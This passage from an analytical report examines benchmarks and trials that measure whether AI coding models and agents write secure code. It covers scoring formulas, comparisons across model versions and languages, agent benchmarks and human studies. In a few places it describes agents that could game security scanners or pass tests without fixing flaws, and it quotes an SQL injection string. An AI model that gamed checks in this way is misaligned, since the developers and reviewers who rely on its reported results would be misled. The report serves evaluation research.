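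Tessa and colleagues also changed the comments in the prompts, for example by rewriting an instruction as a beginner's question or turning "validate inputs" into advice to disable validation. Under such changes, between 3% and 17% of answers were both secure and working. These two examples test different things, because a beginner's question is ordinary use, while a model that writes insecure code when told to disable validation has arguably done what the prompt requested.

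### Four measures and their formulas

Most recent work on this problem uses measures from CWEval. Suppose a tester draws *n* answers to a task, of which *p* work and *b* both work and pass the security tests. Then

func@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *p*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

func-sec@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *b*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random include no success, so func@*k* is the chance that at least one of them works, and func-sec@*k* the chance that at least one works and is secure. With *k* = 1 they reduce to the working rate and the secure-and-working rate. Two further measures follow:

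functionality-security gap = func@*k* − func-sec@*k*

conditional vulnerability rate = (*p* − *b*) / *p*

To calculate the conditional rate, testers first sum *p* and *b* across all tasks in a group, such as those for one weakness or one language.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers to a task work, and 50 of those 80 are secure. The working rate is 0.80 and the secure-and-working rate is 0.50. The gap between them, 0.30, is the chance that a request yields a working program with a flaw. The conditional rate, 30/80 or 0.375, is the chance that a working program has a flaw.

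Neither measure is safe to use alone. A model that always returns an empty function produces no working code, so its gap is zero and its conditional rate is undefined. The next table compares the example model with a hypothetical "hardened" version that deletes some of its risky code.

| Out of 100 answers | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the security tests, working or not | 65 | 85 |
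| Work | 80 | 50 |
| Work and pass the security tests | 50 | 40 |
| Functionality-security gap | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 37.5% | 20% |

The hardened model produces fewer programs that are both secure and working, even though its security-only score, gap and conditional rate all improve. Only the secure-and-working rate shows this decline, so a tester who reports a gap should also report the two rates used to calculate it.

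### One attempt or fifty

Setting *k* = 1 matches everyday risk more closely because it represents a developer who accepts the first answer. With *k* = 50, the measure shows whether the model can produce a secure solution at all. If only 5 of 100 answers to a task are secure and working, func-sec@1 is 0.05, but func-sec@50 is 0.97. To benefit from the higher figure, a developer would have to generate 50 answers and identify a secure one, usually without the kind of attack tests available to the benchmark's testers.

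The larger value of *k* still helps show what kind of problem a model has. One model might write secure code half the time on every task, while another always does so on half the tasks and never on the rest. Both would score 0.50 at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 50 the first would score almost 1 and the second would stay at 0.50. Generating more answers and testing them would help the first model's users a great deal, but wouldn't help the second model's users on the tasks it always fails.

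### Whether newer models are safer

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, used CWEval to test four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, drawing 10 answers per task and reporting results for *k* = 10. Among the newest versions, the gap was 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 points for Llama 4 Scout. The paper concluded that the rate of working code had levelled off at a high level, that the two proprietary families had narrowed the gap only marginally, and that Llama had not narrowed it at all.

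The paper's figures don't support the word "marginally". It reports an improvement of about five points, which matches the first upgrade in each proprietary family. Over all the upgrades, the gap narrowed by 12.9 points for Claude and 21.6 for GPT, about two thirds of GPT's original gap. The share of tasks with working code was already high and rose only slightly, so nearly all of this change came from better security. On this benchmark, the GPT models improved much more in security than in writing working code, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's title.

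Santos de Moura and colleagues extended this work to seven model families, five of them with open weights. The 32 models they tested wrote 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than the first, but none closed the gap. The table shows the change in the gap in percentage points, where negative numbers mean it narrowed.

| Flagship models, first to newest | Change at *k* = 1 | Change at *k* = 50 |
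|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek: V3 to V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax: M2.1 to M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen: 3 to 3.5 | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai: GLM 4.5 to GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot: Kimi K2 to K2.7 Code | −3.7 | not significant |
| Google: Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

These results contradict the contrast that Cannavale and colleagues drew between proprietary and open models. All five open families narrowed the gap at *k* = 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 28 points is close to the 29.6 points that Llama 4 Scout had at *k* = 1 in the earlier study. Llama was the only open family in that study, and it turned out to be unusual. The table is less useful for comparing how fast companies improve, because the periods range from about 5 to 27 months.

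Progress was also uneven within families. OpenAI made all of its gain between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was about three points wider than GPT-5's. At *k* = 50, the middle versions of Qwen, GLM and Kimi had wider gaps than the first ones. In 13 of 22 comparisons between a family's cheaper, compact model and its flagship, the gaps did not differ significantly. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at *k* = 1 was narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

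A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed. The 380,800 programs answer only 119 tasks, and generating more answers to the same tasks doesn't make the tasks more representative. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval for Google's change at *k* = 1 that runs from about a 10-point narrowing to a 5-point widening, so the data are compatible with a sizeable improvement that this benchmark is too small to confirm.

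Some of the measured progress may come from contamination or added reasoning rather than safer coding habits. CWEval's tasks have been public since January 2025, so newer models could have been trained on them and their secure reference answers. The newest OpenAI and Google models also reason before they answer, unlike the first versions. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Cannavale and colleagues switched it off for GPT-5.2 and still found that the gap at *k* = 1 had fallen from 36 points to 14.4. Contamination is harder to rule out, though it would not explain why the same models still fail certain tasks almost every time.

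The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. SecurityBrief reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, funded by the security company Checkmarx, that tested four recent models on 200 tasks from two other benchmarks. The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, but code that both worked and avoided the flaw being tested only 24% to 36% of the time. The gap was at least 47 points, compared with 13 to 28 for the newest flagship models on CWEval.

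### Weaknesses that persist or return

Results for individual weaknesses vary widely around the average. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that almost every working answer to the log-injection tasks was insecure, in every model family and version. Cannavale and colleagues found the same, and Veracode's pass rate for log injection is also very low. Results were nearly as bad for *HTTP response splitting*, in which a program copies text containing line breaks into the header of a web response, letting an attacker rewrite what follows. Only GPT-5 secured more than half of its working answers to those tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost some of that gain. The fix is to remove the line breaks, which any of these models can do if asked, so the failures are more likely due to habit than to lack of ability.

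Newer models sometimes introduced flaws that older ones had avoided. In one task, a program has to search text for whatever the caller specifies. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treats the caller's request as a *regular expression*, a search pattern that allows more flexible matching. But some patterns take an extremely long time to match, so an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can make the program hang.

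Code from OpenAI's newest models also read outside the permitted memory more often, a flaw that GPT-4o never produced in these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflows among the newest models, although the previous version had almost none. Cannavale and colleagues found an even sharper change in out-of-bounds memory reads, with the conditional rate rising from 0% to 100% both between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 and between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

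Such jumps are less dramatic than they look, because several weaknesses in CWEval have only one or two tasks. A change from 0% to 100% may mean that a model now solves a single problem differently. The two studies used the same tasks, so their agreement shows only that the result for those tasks is repeatable. Establishing whether newer models handle memory less safely in general would take many more tasks.

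### Differences between languages

Rates of insecure code vary as much between programming languages as between models. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether AI-generated programs properly check the cryptographic signature on a login token. Among working programs, 73% were insecure in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. Python's rate was lower because its library requires the programmer to name the permitted signing method before it will read a token. The other libraries accept whichever related method is specified in the token, and the models didn't add code to restrict it.

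The order reverses for a task that loads data from a YAML file, where 80% of working Python answers were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript, whose loader is safe by default. But the Python prompt imports the unsafe loader, and most answers use it, so this task is closer to a test of whether a model replaces an unsafe import it is given than of how it writes Python from scratch.

C had the highest conditional rate in 27 of the 32 models, even when Santos de Moura and colleagues compared only the weaknesses that all five languages share. This is partly because C programmers often have to write safety functions that Python or Go provides. Cannavale and colleagues had concluded that language made little difference, because the gap followed a similar pattern in each. Both findings can be true if, for example, Python is much safer for signatures and much worse for YAML, so that its average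 looks ordinary. But such an average would badly mislead a team that writes login code in Go.

### The same results as progress or stagnation

The results for Google's two flagship models show how much scores depend on the measure used. The secure-and-working rates and the conditional rates in this table are calculated from figures published by Santos de Moura and colleagues.

| At *k* = 1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
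|---|---|---|
| Working rate | 69% | 94% |
| Secure-and-working rate | about 38% | 66% |
| Functionality-security gap | about 31 points | 28 points |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | about 45% | about 30% |

The size and direction of the change depend on the measure. The secure-and-working rate rose by almost three quarters, the gap barely moved, and the conditional rate fell by a third. At *k* = 50, however, the gap narrowed significantly.

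Whether the gap or the conditional rate better reflects risk depends on what developers do with code that doesn't work. If they discard it and write the function themselves, 1,000 requests for functions like CWEval's would leave about 310 insecure programs from the old model and 280 from the new one, in line with the small change in the gap. If they keep asking until they have 1,000 working functions, roughly 450 would be insecure with the old model and 300 with the new one, in line with the conditional rate. The second behaviour seems more typical of people who rely on an assistant. In that case, the conditional rate is the better estimate of *v*, the vulnerable share of accepted code, in the chain from score to harm.

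But the conditional rate covers only the tasks a model can solve, so it can make a more capable model look less secure. Suppose an old model always solves an easy task, with a flaw in 10% of its answers, and never solves a hard one. A new model does equally well on the easy task and also always solves the hard one, with a flaw in half of its answers to the hard task. The conditional rate rises from 10% to 30% and the gap from 5 points to 30, although the new model is just as secure on the easy task. Its secure-and-working rate rises from 45% to 70%. Testers can check for this effect by comparing models only on tasks that both can solve.

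The threshold for "working" matters too. Dai and colleagues consider it too strict to demand that a program pass every functional test, since a developer can easily finish one that is nearly right. Their alternative, SAFE, gives an insecure program zero and a secure one

(*e*<sup>*s*</sup> − 1) / (*e* − 1)

where *s* is the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests gets 0.38. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec lowered GPT-4o's rate of fully working, secure programs from 4.0% to 3.5%, but raised its SAFE score from 0.107 to 0.123. By one measure PromSec did slight harm, and by the other it helped. The stricter measure seems preferable for judging security, because the part missing from an unfinished program may be the part where the flaw would have been.

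## Testing coding agents in real repositories and whole applications

Most of the benchmarks described so far test one function or one short program, but many developers now have coding agents make entire changes to a repository. The security of those changes depends on many things that a single function doesn't contain.

### What a single function leaves out

Copilot filled the gap in the unsubscribe page without the context that a real mailing-list application would provide. In a real application, the page that receives the visitor's address and the function that deletes the record are probably in different files. The project may already have a helper that sends queries to the database safely, and calling it would then be the best solution. The page may need to check that the visitor is logged in. A settings file controls whether error messages reveal details of the database to strangers,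 and one of the project's libraries may have a known vulnerability.

An agent can look these things up, run the project's tests and correct its work. But ordinary tests use ordinary email addresses, so they will catch a deletion function that doesn't work but miss one that lets an attacker delete everything. Running tests should therefore improve the code's functionality more than its security.

### Whole applications written from nothing

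BaxBench gives a model a description of a web application's backend (the part that runs on the server) and a specification of the requests it must answer. The model writes the whole backend, and testers attack it with working exploits. *SECODEPLT* (2024), which introduces its own benchmark, lists 392 BaxBench tasks in six programming languages, covering 13 types of weakness.

BaxBench's tasks are large enough to include logins, stored data and file handling. However, each one starts with an empty project, while much professional programming involves changing an existing one. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model uses a project's existing safe helper functions or breaks an assumption that the older code relies on.

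Writing a backend is also hard for reasons unrelated to security. *SoK* tested models and coding agents on BaxBench and found that many failed to produce a backend that ran, so they failed before security could be tested. A rise in the secure-and-working rate on BaxBench may therefore mean only that more backends run.

### Repeating the change that introduced a flaw

*SecureVibeBench* (2025) tests whether an agent given the same job as a human developer makes the same mistake. To build it, Chen, Huang and colleagues had to find the exact change that introduced each flaw, which projects rarely record.

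The researchers started with 4,993 flaws in open-source C and C++ software, mostly basic components such as the curl networking library. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs generated inputs until something crashes, and from a related collection called ARVO. Each flaw has an input that triggers it. The researchers traced the repaired lines back through each project's history and found a change suspected of introducing the flaw in 1,632 cases. They kept a flaw only if the input triggered it in the version with the suspect change, but not in the version just before it or in the repaired one. This left 254 flaws. After further checks and the removal of very complex cases, 105 tasks from 41 projects remained.

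The agent receives the project as it stood before the change, along with a description of about 200 words that GPT-4.1 wrote from the original change, with instructions not to mention security. The projects average 2,845 files, and the developers' own changes average 42.5 lines in 1.9 files. The testers run the project's tests on the agent's version, try the original triggering input, and use Semgrep to scan for new problems.

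The best result came from SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It produced working code for 49 of the 105 tasks, and the code for 25 of them (23.8% of all tasks) also passed both security checks. With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 33%. The best agent in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* scored 25%, but on different tasks, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The models are older than the newest flagship models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, and current agents may do considerably better.

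SusVibes, another benchmark from 2025, also has agents edit several files in a real project. According to Chen, Huang and colleagues, it builds each task from the version of the code just before developers fixed the flaw. By then the flaw may have been there for years, and the surrounding code may have changed. They also say that SusVibes checks only for the historical flaw. Both criticisms come from the makers of a competing benchmark, SecureVibeBench, but the first identifies a real difference. SecureVibeBench reconstructs the developer's original situation more closely, though doing so meant discarding nearly 98% of the flaws it started with.

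SecureVibeBench covers a narrow range of weaknesses. All its tasks concern memory-safety flaws in C and C++ that an automatic tool could trigger, so the benchmark can't include a missing login check. One project, the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, supplies 16 of the tasks. The mix of memory flaws also affects the overall results. Overflows of heap memory, which programs request as they run, account for 46.7% of the tasks, but only about 10% of the agents' answers to those tasks worked but repeated the flaw. For the seven tasks involving copies made without a size check, the figure was 33%.

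### When the description contains the flaw

One of the published tasks raises a problem with the descriptions. It involves a function in RawSpeed, a library that decodes photographs, that calculates points on a curve. Under the description, the agent must raise any value below the permitted minimum and use an *assertion*, which stops the program if a condition is false, to ensure that no value exceeds the maximum. That assertion was part of the original flaw, because a malicious file could push a value above the maximum, trigger the assertion and crash the program.

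The agent OpenHands, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed the description, and its code counted as vulnerable. Another agent, Aider, running DeepSeek-V3.1, did the same but also lowered values that were too high, so the assertion never fired, and its code counted as secure. Chen, Huang and colleagues present the description as free of security bias and credit DeepSeek with strong reasoning. A careful engineer might well have made the same change as DeepSeek, but the description prescribed the flawed design, much as a CyberSecEval summary can specify `strcpy`. If many of the 105 descriptions do this, the failure rate partly measures how closely an agent follows its instructions. The general prompt also discourages extra protection, because it calls for the minimal changes that satisfy the description.

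Agents sometimes add code anyway. One task required a program to write its output to a temporary directory. The human developer's code only wrote the file, but SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.1 first made sure the directory existed by passing a command to the operating system's shell. This can let an attacker run commands if the directory name comes from outside the program. The original triggering input would not reveal this new risk, but Semgrep flagged it.

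Semgrep's alarms are unreliable, however. When the researchers reviewed a sample by hand, they judged 11.4% of the flagged programs vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless. They call flagged code "suspicious" rather than vulnerable, but still don't count it as secure. On average, 11.6% of answers were secure and working, and another 4.9% worked but were suspicious. Counting the harmless half of those as secure would raise the average to about 14%. Counting the flaws Semgrep missed would lower it. In Pellew and Raza's tests on Python applications, Semgrep missed more than four in five flaws.

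### Why a low score is not a flaw rate

Every task in SecureVibeBench comes from a change in which a developer introduced a flaw. Such changes are a small and unusual part of programming. If developers made 1,000 changes to a project and introduced a flaw in 20 of them, the benchmark would include only those 20 and would not test agents on the other 980.

| Flawed changes | Developers | Agent A | Agent B |
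|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 20 in the benchmark | 20 (100%) | 10 (50%) | 8 (40%) |
| Among the other 980 | 0 | 5 (0.5%) | 39 (4%) |
| Among all 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 15 (1.5%) | 47 (4.7%) |

Agent A fails half of the benchmark but introduces a flaw in only 1.5% of all its changes. Agent B scores better on the benchmark but introduces three times as many flaws overall, because it makes mistakes in changes where the developers made none. Both agents look safer than the developers on the 20 selected changes, but only agent A is safer across all changes.

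The numbers are invented, and two real agents may well rank in the same order on both sets of changes, but testers can't tell from this benchmark. They would need a random sample of ordinary changes, including many that nobody has connected with a flaw. Such a sample would be hard to check, because no triggering inputs exist for undiscovered flaws. Chen, Huang and colleagues want their benchmark to allow fair comparisons between humans and agents, but as in CyberSecEval, the design guarantees that the human developers failed every task.

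### Single functions inside real projects

Three other benchmarks test models on writing individual functions, with some of the context taken from real or realistic projects. To build *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with the 4,000 most popular Java repositories on GitHub. They ran CodeQL, selected 532 repositories with many alarms, and collected more than 20,000 possible flaws. They kept functions that compiled and were covered by at least one existing test, then had GPT-4.1 and two security engineers remove false alarms. This left 105 tasks from 30 repositories.

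In these tasks, untrusted data can pass through many functions before it does harm. It takes more than three steps between functions in 21% of the tasks and 34 in the longest case, which no isolated function could reproduce. But the models do not work as agents, and they answer without running anything. The basic prompt describes the function and gives one example of the required format, apparently without the project's other code, so a model may have to call code it has never seen. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote working code for only 17 tasks (16.2%). No model wrote code that was both working and secure for more than six tasks (under 6%). GPT-4.1 did so for four of the five code-quality tasks, so at most two of its successes came from the other 100.

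More than half of the tasks (56.2%) concern log injection, a weakness that models also handle badly in other benchmarks. The secure-and-working rate of below 6% therefore partly reflects the large share of log injection tasks.

CodeQL influences both the choice of tasks and the scores. A flaw that CodeQL cannot detect never becomes a task, and an answer that raises no alarm counts as secure. If there is an alarm, several language models review it, and another makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues checked this procedure on 89 alarms, only 44.9% of which were real flaws. The models upheld 98% of the real flaws, and 81.7% of the alarms they upheld were real. Because the sample consisted entirely of CodeQL alarms, the 98% does not account for flaws that CodeQL misses.

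SecCodeBench-V2 uses 98 flaws from Alibaba's internal software rather than public code. The company's security experts removed sensitive details and built a small working project around each flaw. Models are unlikely to have seen the original code in training, but this advantage will fade now that the benchmark is public. The benchmark covers 22 types of weakness in five languages, but more than half of the cases are in Java and only four are in JavaScript. The rebuilt projects also leave out most of the software that surrounded the original flaws.

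Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe how to score the benchmark but report no model scores. Each case has four versions, in which the model either writes a function or repairs an insecure one, with or without a brief reminder about security. Critical flaws count four times as much as medium ones, so the 34 critical cases carry 55% of the weight. Writing and repairing count equally, so a model that succeeds on 40% of the writing tasks and 80% of the repairs gets the same overall score, 60%, as one with the opposite results. Only the writing scores are relevant to how securely a model writes new code.

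The functional tests can also be weak. In one example, the model has to repair a function that measures network delay with the `ping` command. The three published functional tests check that the program runs `ping` and that the delay isn't negative or too long. A function that ran `ping` and always returned zero would pass them all.

SeCodePLT has the broadest coverage of the three, with 44 types of weakness in Python, Java, C and C++. *SECODEPLT* describes about 1,600 human-checked examples, which language models expanded to more than 5,900 by rewording the requests and renaming parts of the code. The variants help show whether a result depends on wording, but they add no new security problems, so the benchmark provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

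The examples also differ in realism. Researchers wrote the Python tasks by hand, adapted the Java ones from an artificial test suite, and took the C and C++ ones from ARVO. The models receive definitions of the functions and variables that the C code uses, which is more help than RealSec-bench's basic prompt gives. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, the two best models, still gave non-working answers more than half the time in C and C++ and about 40% of the time in Java. *SECODEPLT* reports that no model wrote a vulnerability other than the intended one, but this is weak reassurance because the security tests look for the intended one.

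### The model or the model plus its tools

An agent's score depends on both the model and the program that connects it to the project. This program controls which files the model can read, which commands it can run and when it stops. Chen, Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of three such programs. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 105, for which the code was both secure and working. The Aider column is calculated from their published averages, and the DeepSeek row is approximate.

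| | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 15 | about 15 | about 15 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first with SWE-agent or OpenHands, but below DeepSeek with Aider. Aider often loaded more files at once than the model could take in, so its worse results have little to do with security. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 had already drafted the change, but Aider then tried to add 13 files to the conversation and the model's answer came back empty. SWE-agent and OpenHands, which read files a few at a time, solved the same task securely with the same model.

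Smaller differences between tools may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a good agent program can make up for a weaker model, and cite GPT-5's scores of 19.0% with OpenAI's Codex and 17.1% with OpenHands. Those scores differ by only two tasks, and the researchers ran each combination once.

For a company choosing a product, the combined score is the relevant one if its developers will use the same tool with similar settings. A claim about the model alone requires results from several tools, or at least from the same tool for every model. Even then, the models' ranking may change with another tool, as it did with Aider.

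The agents in SecureVibeBench could compile code and write and run their own tests. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that OpenHands gives the model no security tools and that its standard prompt doesn't mention security. If the agents also ran the Semgrep scanner and cleared every alarm, their average score could rise from 11.6% to at most about 16.5%, assuming they broke nothing and the scanner had no other effect. Much of that gain would come from rewriting harmless code. The original triggering inputs would still work on programs whose flaws Semgrep missed.

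Access to a scanner could affect an agent's score much more on RealSec-bench, because CodeQL detected the original flaw in every task and any answer that raises no alarm counts as secure. An agent with access to CodeQL could keep changing its code until the alarm disappeared, whether or not the code had become safer. Its score would then mostly measure its ability to avoid CodeQL alarms. A fairer test would let the agent use one scanner and judge the result with another, or with attacks the agent hasn't seen.

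### Security instructions and feedback

Security reminders improved results in some benchmarks and not in others. *SECODEPLT* tested reminders that name the danger in each task, such as one that stresses access control for a task on user permissions. These consistently improved the tested models' results in every language. BRACE's guidance about relevant risks also helped on BaxBench.

Wang and colleagues instead used the same five general principles for every task. With these, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 produced more answers that were both secure and working, and no fewer working answers overall. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the working rate fell from 16.2% to 9.5%, or from 17 tasks to 10. The drop could be partly chance, but it is a reason not to assume that general advice is harmless.

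The difference between specific and general advice is a plausible explanation, though the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and oracles. *SoK* describes programs that appear to follow the relevant security principle but remain open to attack because the principle doesn't specify what the operation requires. A model told to "validate all input" still has to work out which characters are dangerous in a log. But specific reminders give away part of the answer. Benchmark makers can write them because they know which flaw each task targets, whereas a developer adding a feature may not know which danger to mention.

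Adding more code from the project to the prompt made little difference to security in RealSec-bench. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of finding relevant code: matching words, matching meaning, and using CodeQL to find the functions through which dangerous data flowed. The best results were 7.6%, or eight tasks, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with matching by meaning and for Qwen3 with matching by words. GPT-4.1's security results did not change under any method. The CodeQL method often did worse than the broader searches, even though it seemed the best suited to security. The researchers think this is because it left out helpers and class definitions that the new function needed to compile.

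Feedback can raise a model's score without making its working code any safer. In SecCodeBench-V2, a model receives the error messages when its code fails the functional tests and can retry up to three times, but it can't retry after failing a security test. Suppose 60 of 100 first attempts work and 30 of those are secure. If error messages help the model repair 20 more and half of those are secure, the secure-and-working rate rises from 30% to 40%, although half of the working programs still contain a flaw. Limiting feedback to functional errors is realistic, since developers see error messages and seldom see a failed attack.

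Some newer systems give the model security feedback. *SoK* describes AutoSafeCoder, which combines a coding agent with one that runs static analysis and another that tests the code with generated inputs, and SCGAgent, which follows secure-coding guidelines and writes its own tests. With SCGAgent, a model that doesn't reason before answering can rival models that do. *SoK* also warns that an agent may pass the tests without fixing the underlying flaw, and that few studies have tried such systems on whole applications. If an agent is told that the input `x' OR '1'='1` broke its unsubscribe page, it may separate the data from the query, or it may just delete the word "OR" from the input. Testers can distinguish the two only by running attacks that were left out of the feedback.

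## Accounting for developers and code review

A benchmark scores code as the model returns it. Before that code reaches users, a developer has usually written the request, accepted or edited the answer, and passed it to someone for review. Each step can remove or add flaws. A developer building the unsubscribe page might tell the model to keep the address out of the query text, notice that the model put it there and fix it, or paste the answer in and rely on a reviewer to catch the problem.

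### Two early trials that seem to disagree

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, two hours to write several short programs. They randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of fully secure answers to the five tasks analysed. The C figures are sums from the published breakdown.

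| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to an SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the file task, one participant asked the assistant for code that rejects any path outside `/safedir`. The assistant returned a function that checks whether the path begins with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. But `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check, even though the `..` leads back out of the directory.

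The statistical evidence is weaker than the abstract's claim that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Across all tasks, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the 95% interval implied by the reported standard error runs from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase (p = 0.056). The paper also gives two figures for the share of unassisted answers open to SQL injection: 7% in the text and 21% in the table. Only 21% makes that group's categories add up to 100%. The share for assisted answers was 36%, which is significantly higher than 7%, but its difference from 21% is well within chance.

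Participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, in every task. In the file task, the average trust rating for the assistant was 4.0 among those who wrote insecure answers and 1.5 among those who wrote secure ones. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of secure answers had needed significant edits to the assistant's output. Editing may have made the code safer, or people who already knew about security may have edited more.

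In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found much less harm. They gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and 58 submitted code. Half had suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three researchers then spent 66 person-hours searching the code for security bugs, without knowing which students had the assistant. They concluded that the assisted group produced critical bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group's.

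This conclusion comes from a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether the data rule out harm larger than a chosen margin. Medical researchers use it to check that a treatment's side effects are acceptably small. The margin here is 10% of the control group's rate, so if that group had 10 bugs per 1,000 lines, up to 11 would be acceptable. Sandoval and colleagues took the 10% from medical practice and acknowledge that software security has no agreed figure.

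The assisted students also wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines to the control group's 248. If both groups had written the same number of bugs, the assisted group would have had 12% fewer bugs per line. The researchers therefore also counted bugs per function, a measure that extra lines don't lower. Within the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students wrote and 36% were in suggestions they accepted. Comparing the bug rates of the two sources would also require knowing how much code came from each.

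The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their C task, where the assistant often returned JavaScript or Go and nobody copied its output directly. Their clearest differences came in tasks that depend on knowledge missing from the request, such as which encryption methods are unsafe. The outcome measures differ too. In the signing task, no answer from either group was rated "insecure", and the assisted group scored lower because of answers that were only partly secure or that the researchers could not judge. The participants are a less likely explanation, since most were students in both trials, though those in one trial had two hours for unrelated problems and those in the other had two weeks for a single project with tests supplied.

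### Trials published in 2026

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired freelance developers to build a small web application with user accounts. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and checked each working submission for five common flaws. The average score out of 5 was 1.81 for the group without AI, 2.07 for the group with free Gemini, and 2.26 for the group with paid Gemini.

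None of these differences was significant after adjustment for experience and multiple comparisons, but that is not good evidence that Gemini made no difference. Before the correction for multiple comparisons, the paid version raised the odds of passing a check by an estimated 54%, with an interval from 6% to 125%. The gains were concentrated in two flaws. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with it, and the rate of SQL injection flaws was 21% without AI and about 10% with it. Around 95% of submissions in every group were open to *cross-site request forgery*, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend.

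Jost and colleagues also report that experienced programmers wrote safer code. The size of that effect is unclear, because the paper gives the increase in odds per standard deviation of experience as 43% in the text and 23% in the table. The groups may also not be comparable, because the researchers excluded developers after assigning them to groups. Of the 189 who finished, they excluded 30 for using the wrong tools or none, then another 21 whose programs didn't work.

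In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues had 44 professional developers each complete one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account through OAuth, a standard for granting such access without sharing a password. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the OAuth task working, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

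No program was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for instance, no program checked that the server's certificate matched its name, so an attacker could impersonate the server. Counting fully secure programs therefore cannot show whether Copilot helped or hurt. The conditional vulnerability rate was 100% in both conditions, but the number of working, insecure OAuth programs doubled with Copilot because it helped more people finish.

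Mousavi and colleagues had told participants that security would be assessed, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One told Copilot to act as a security expert and still received code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected this when the participant asked it to check again. The researchers later added a request for a security review to the 38 saved conversations. Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing name checks. In the OAuth task, it didn't mention several of the missing protections.

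A company can automate such requests. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) covers 400 web applications built with two agentic coding tools. Adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements reduced reported findings by about a third for both tools. The tools also chose which outside libraries to install for the requested security features, and weaknesses in those libraries don't appear in the generated source code.

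The 2026 trials do not support the idea that assistants generally make developers' code less secure, but neither trial tested a coding agent, and the models they used are already old. Newer models do better on CWEval, so developers using current agents may get safer code, but they may also read less of it.

### Finding a fair human comparison

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare and Nagappan, 2022) compared Copilot with human developers by having it complete C and C++ code from the point where a developer had introduced a known vulnerability. Copilot repeated the flaw about 33% of the time and wrote the fix that developers later made about 25% of the time. In the remaining 42% or so, it wrote something else, which could be safe, broken or insecure in a different way.

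Asare and Nagappan conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. Their result shows that Copilot doesn't repeat every human mistake. But as with CyberSecEval and SecureVibeBench, the study includes only cases where the humans failed, and contamination is possible. A fair test would give the same unfinished code to other developers who don't know about the flaw, and would also include ordinary changes.

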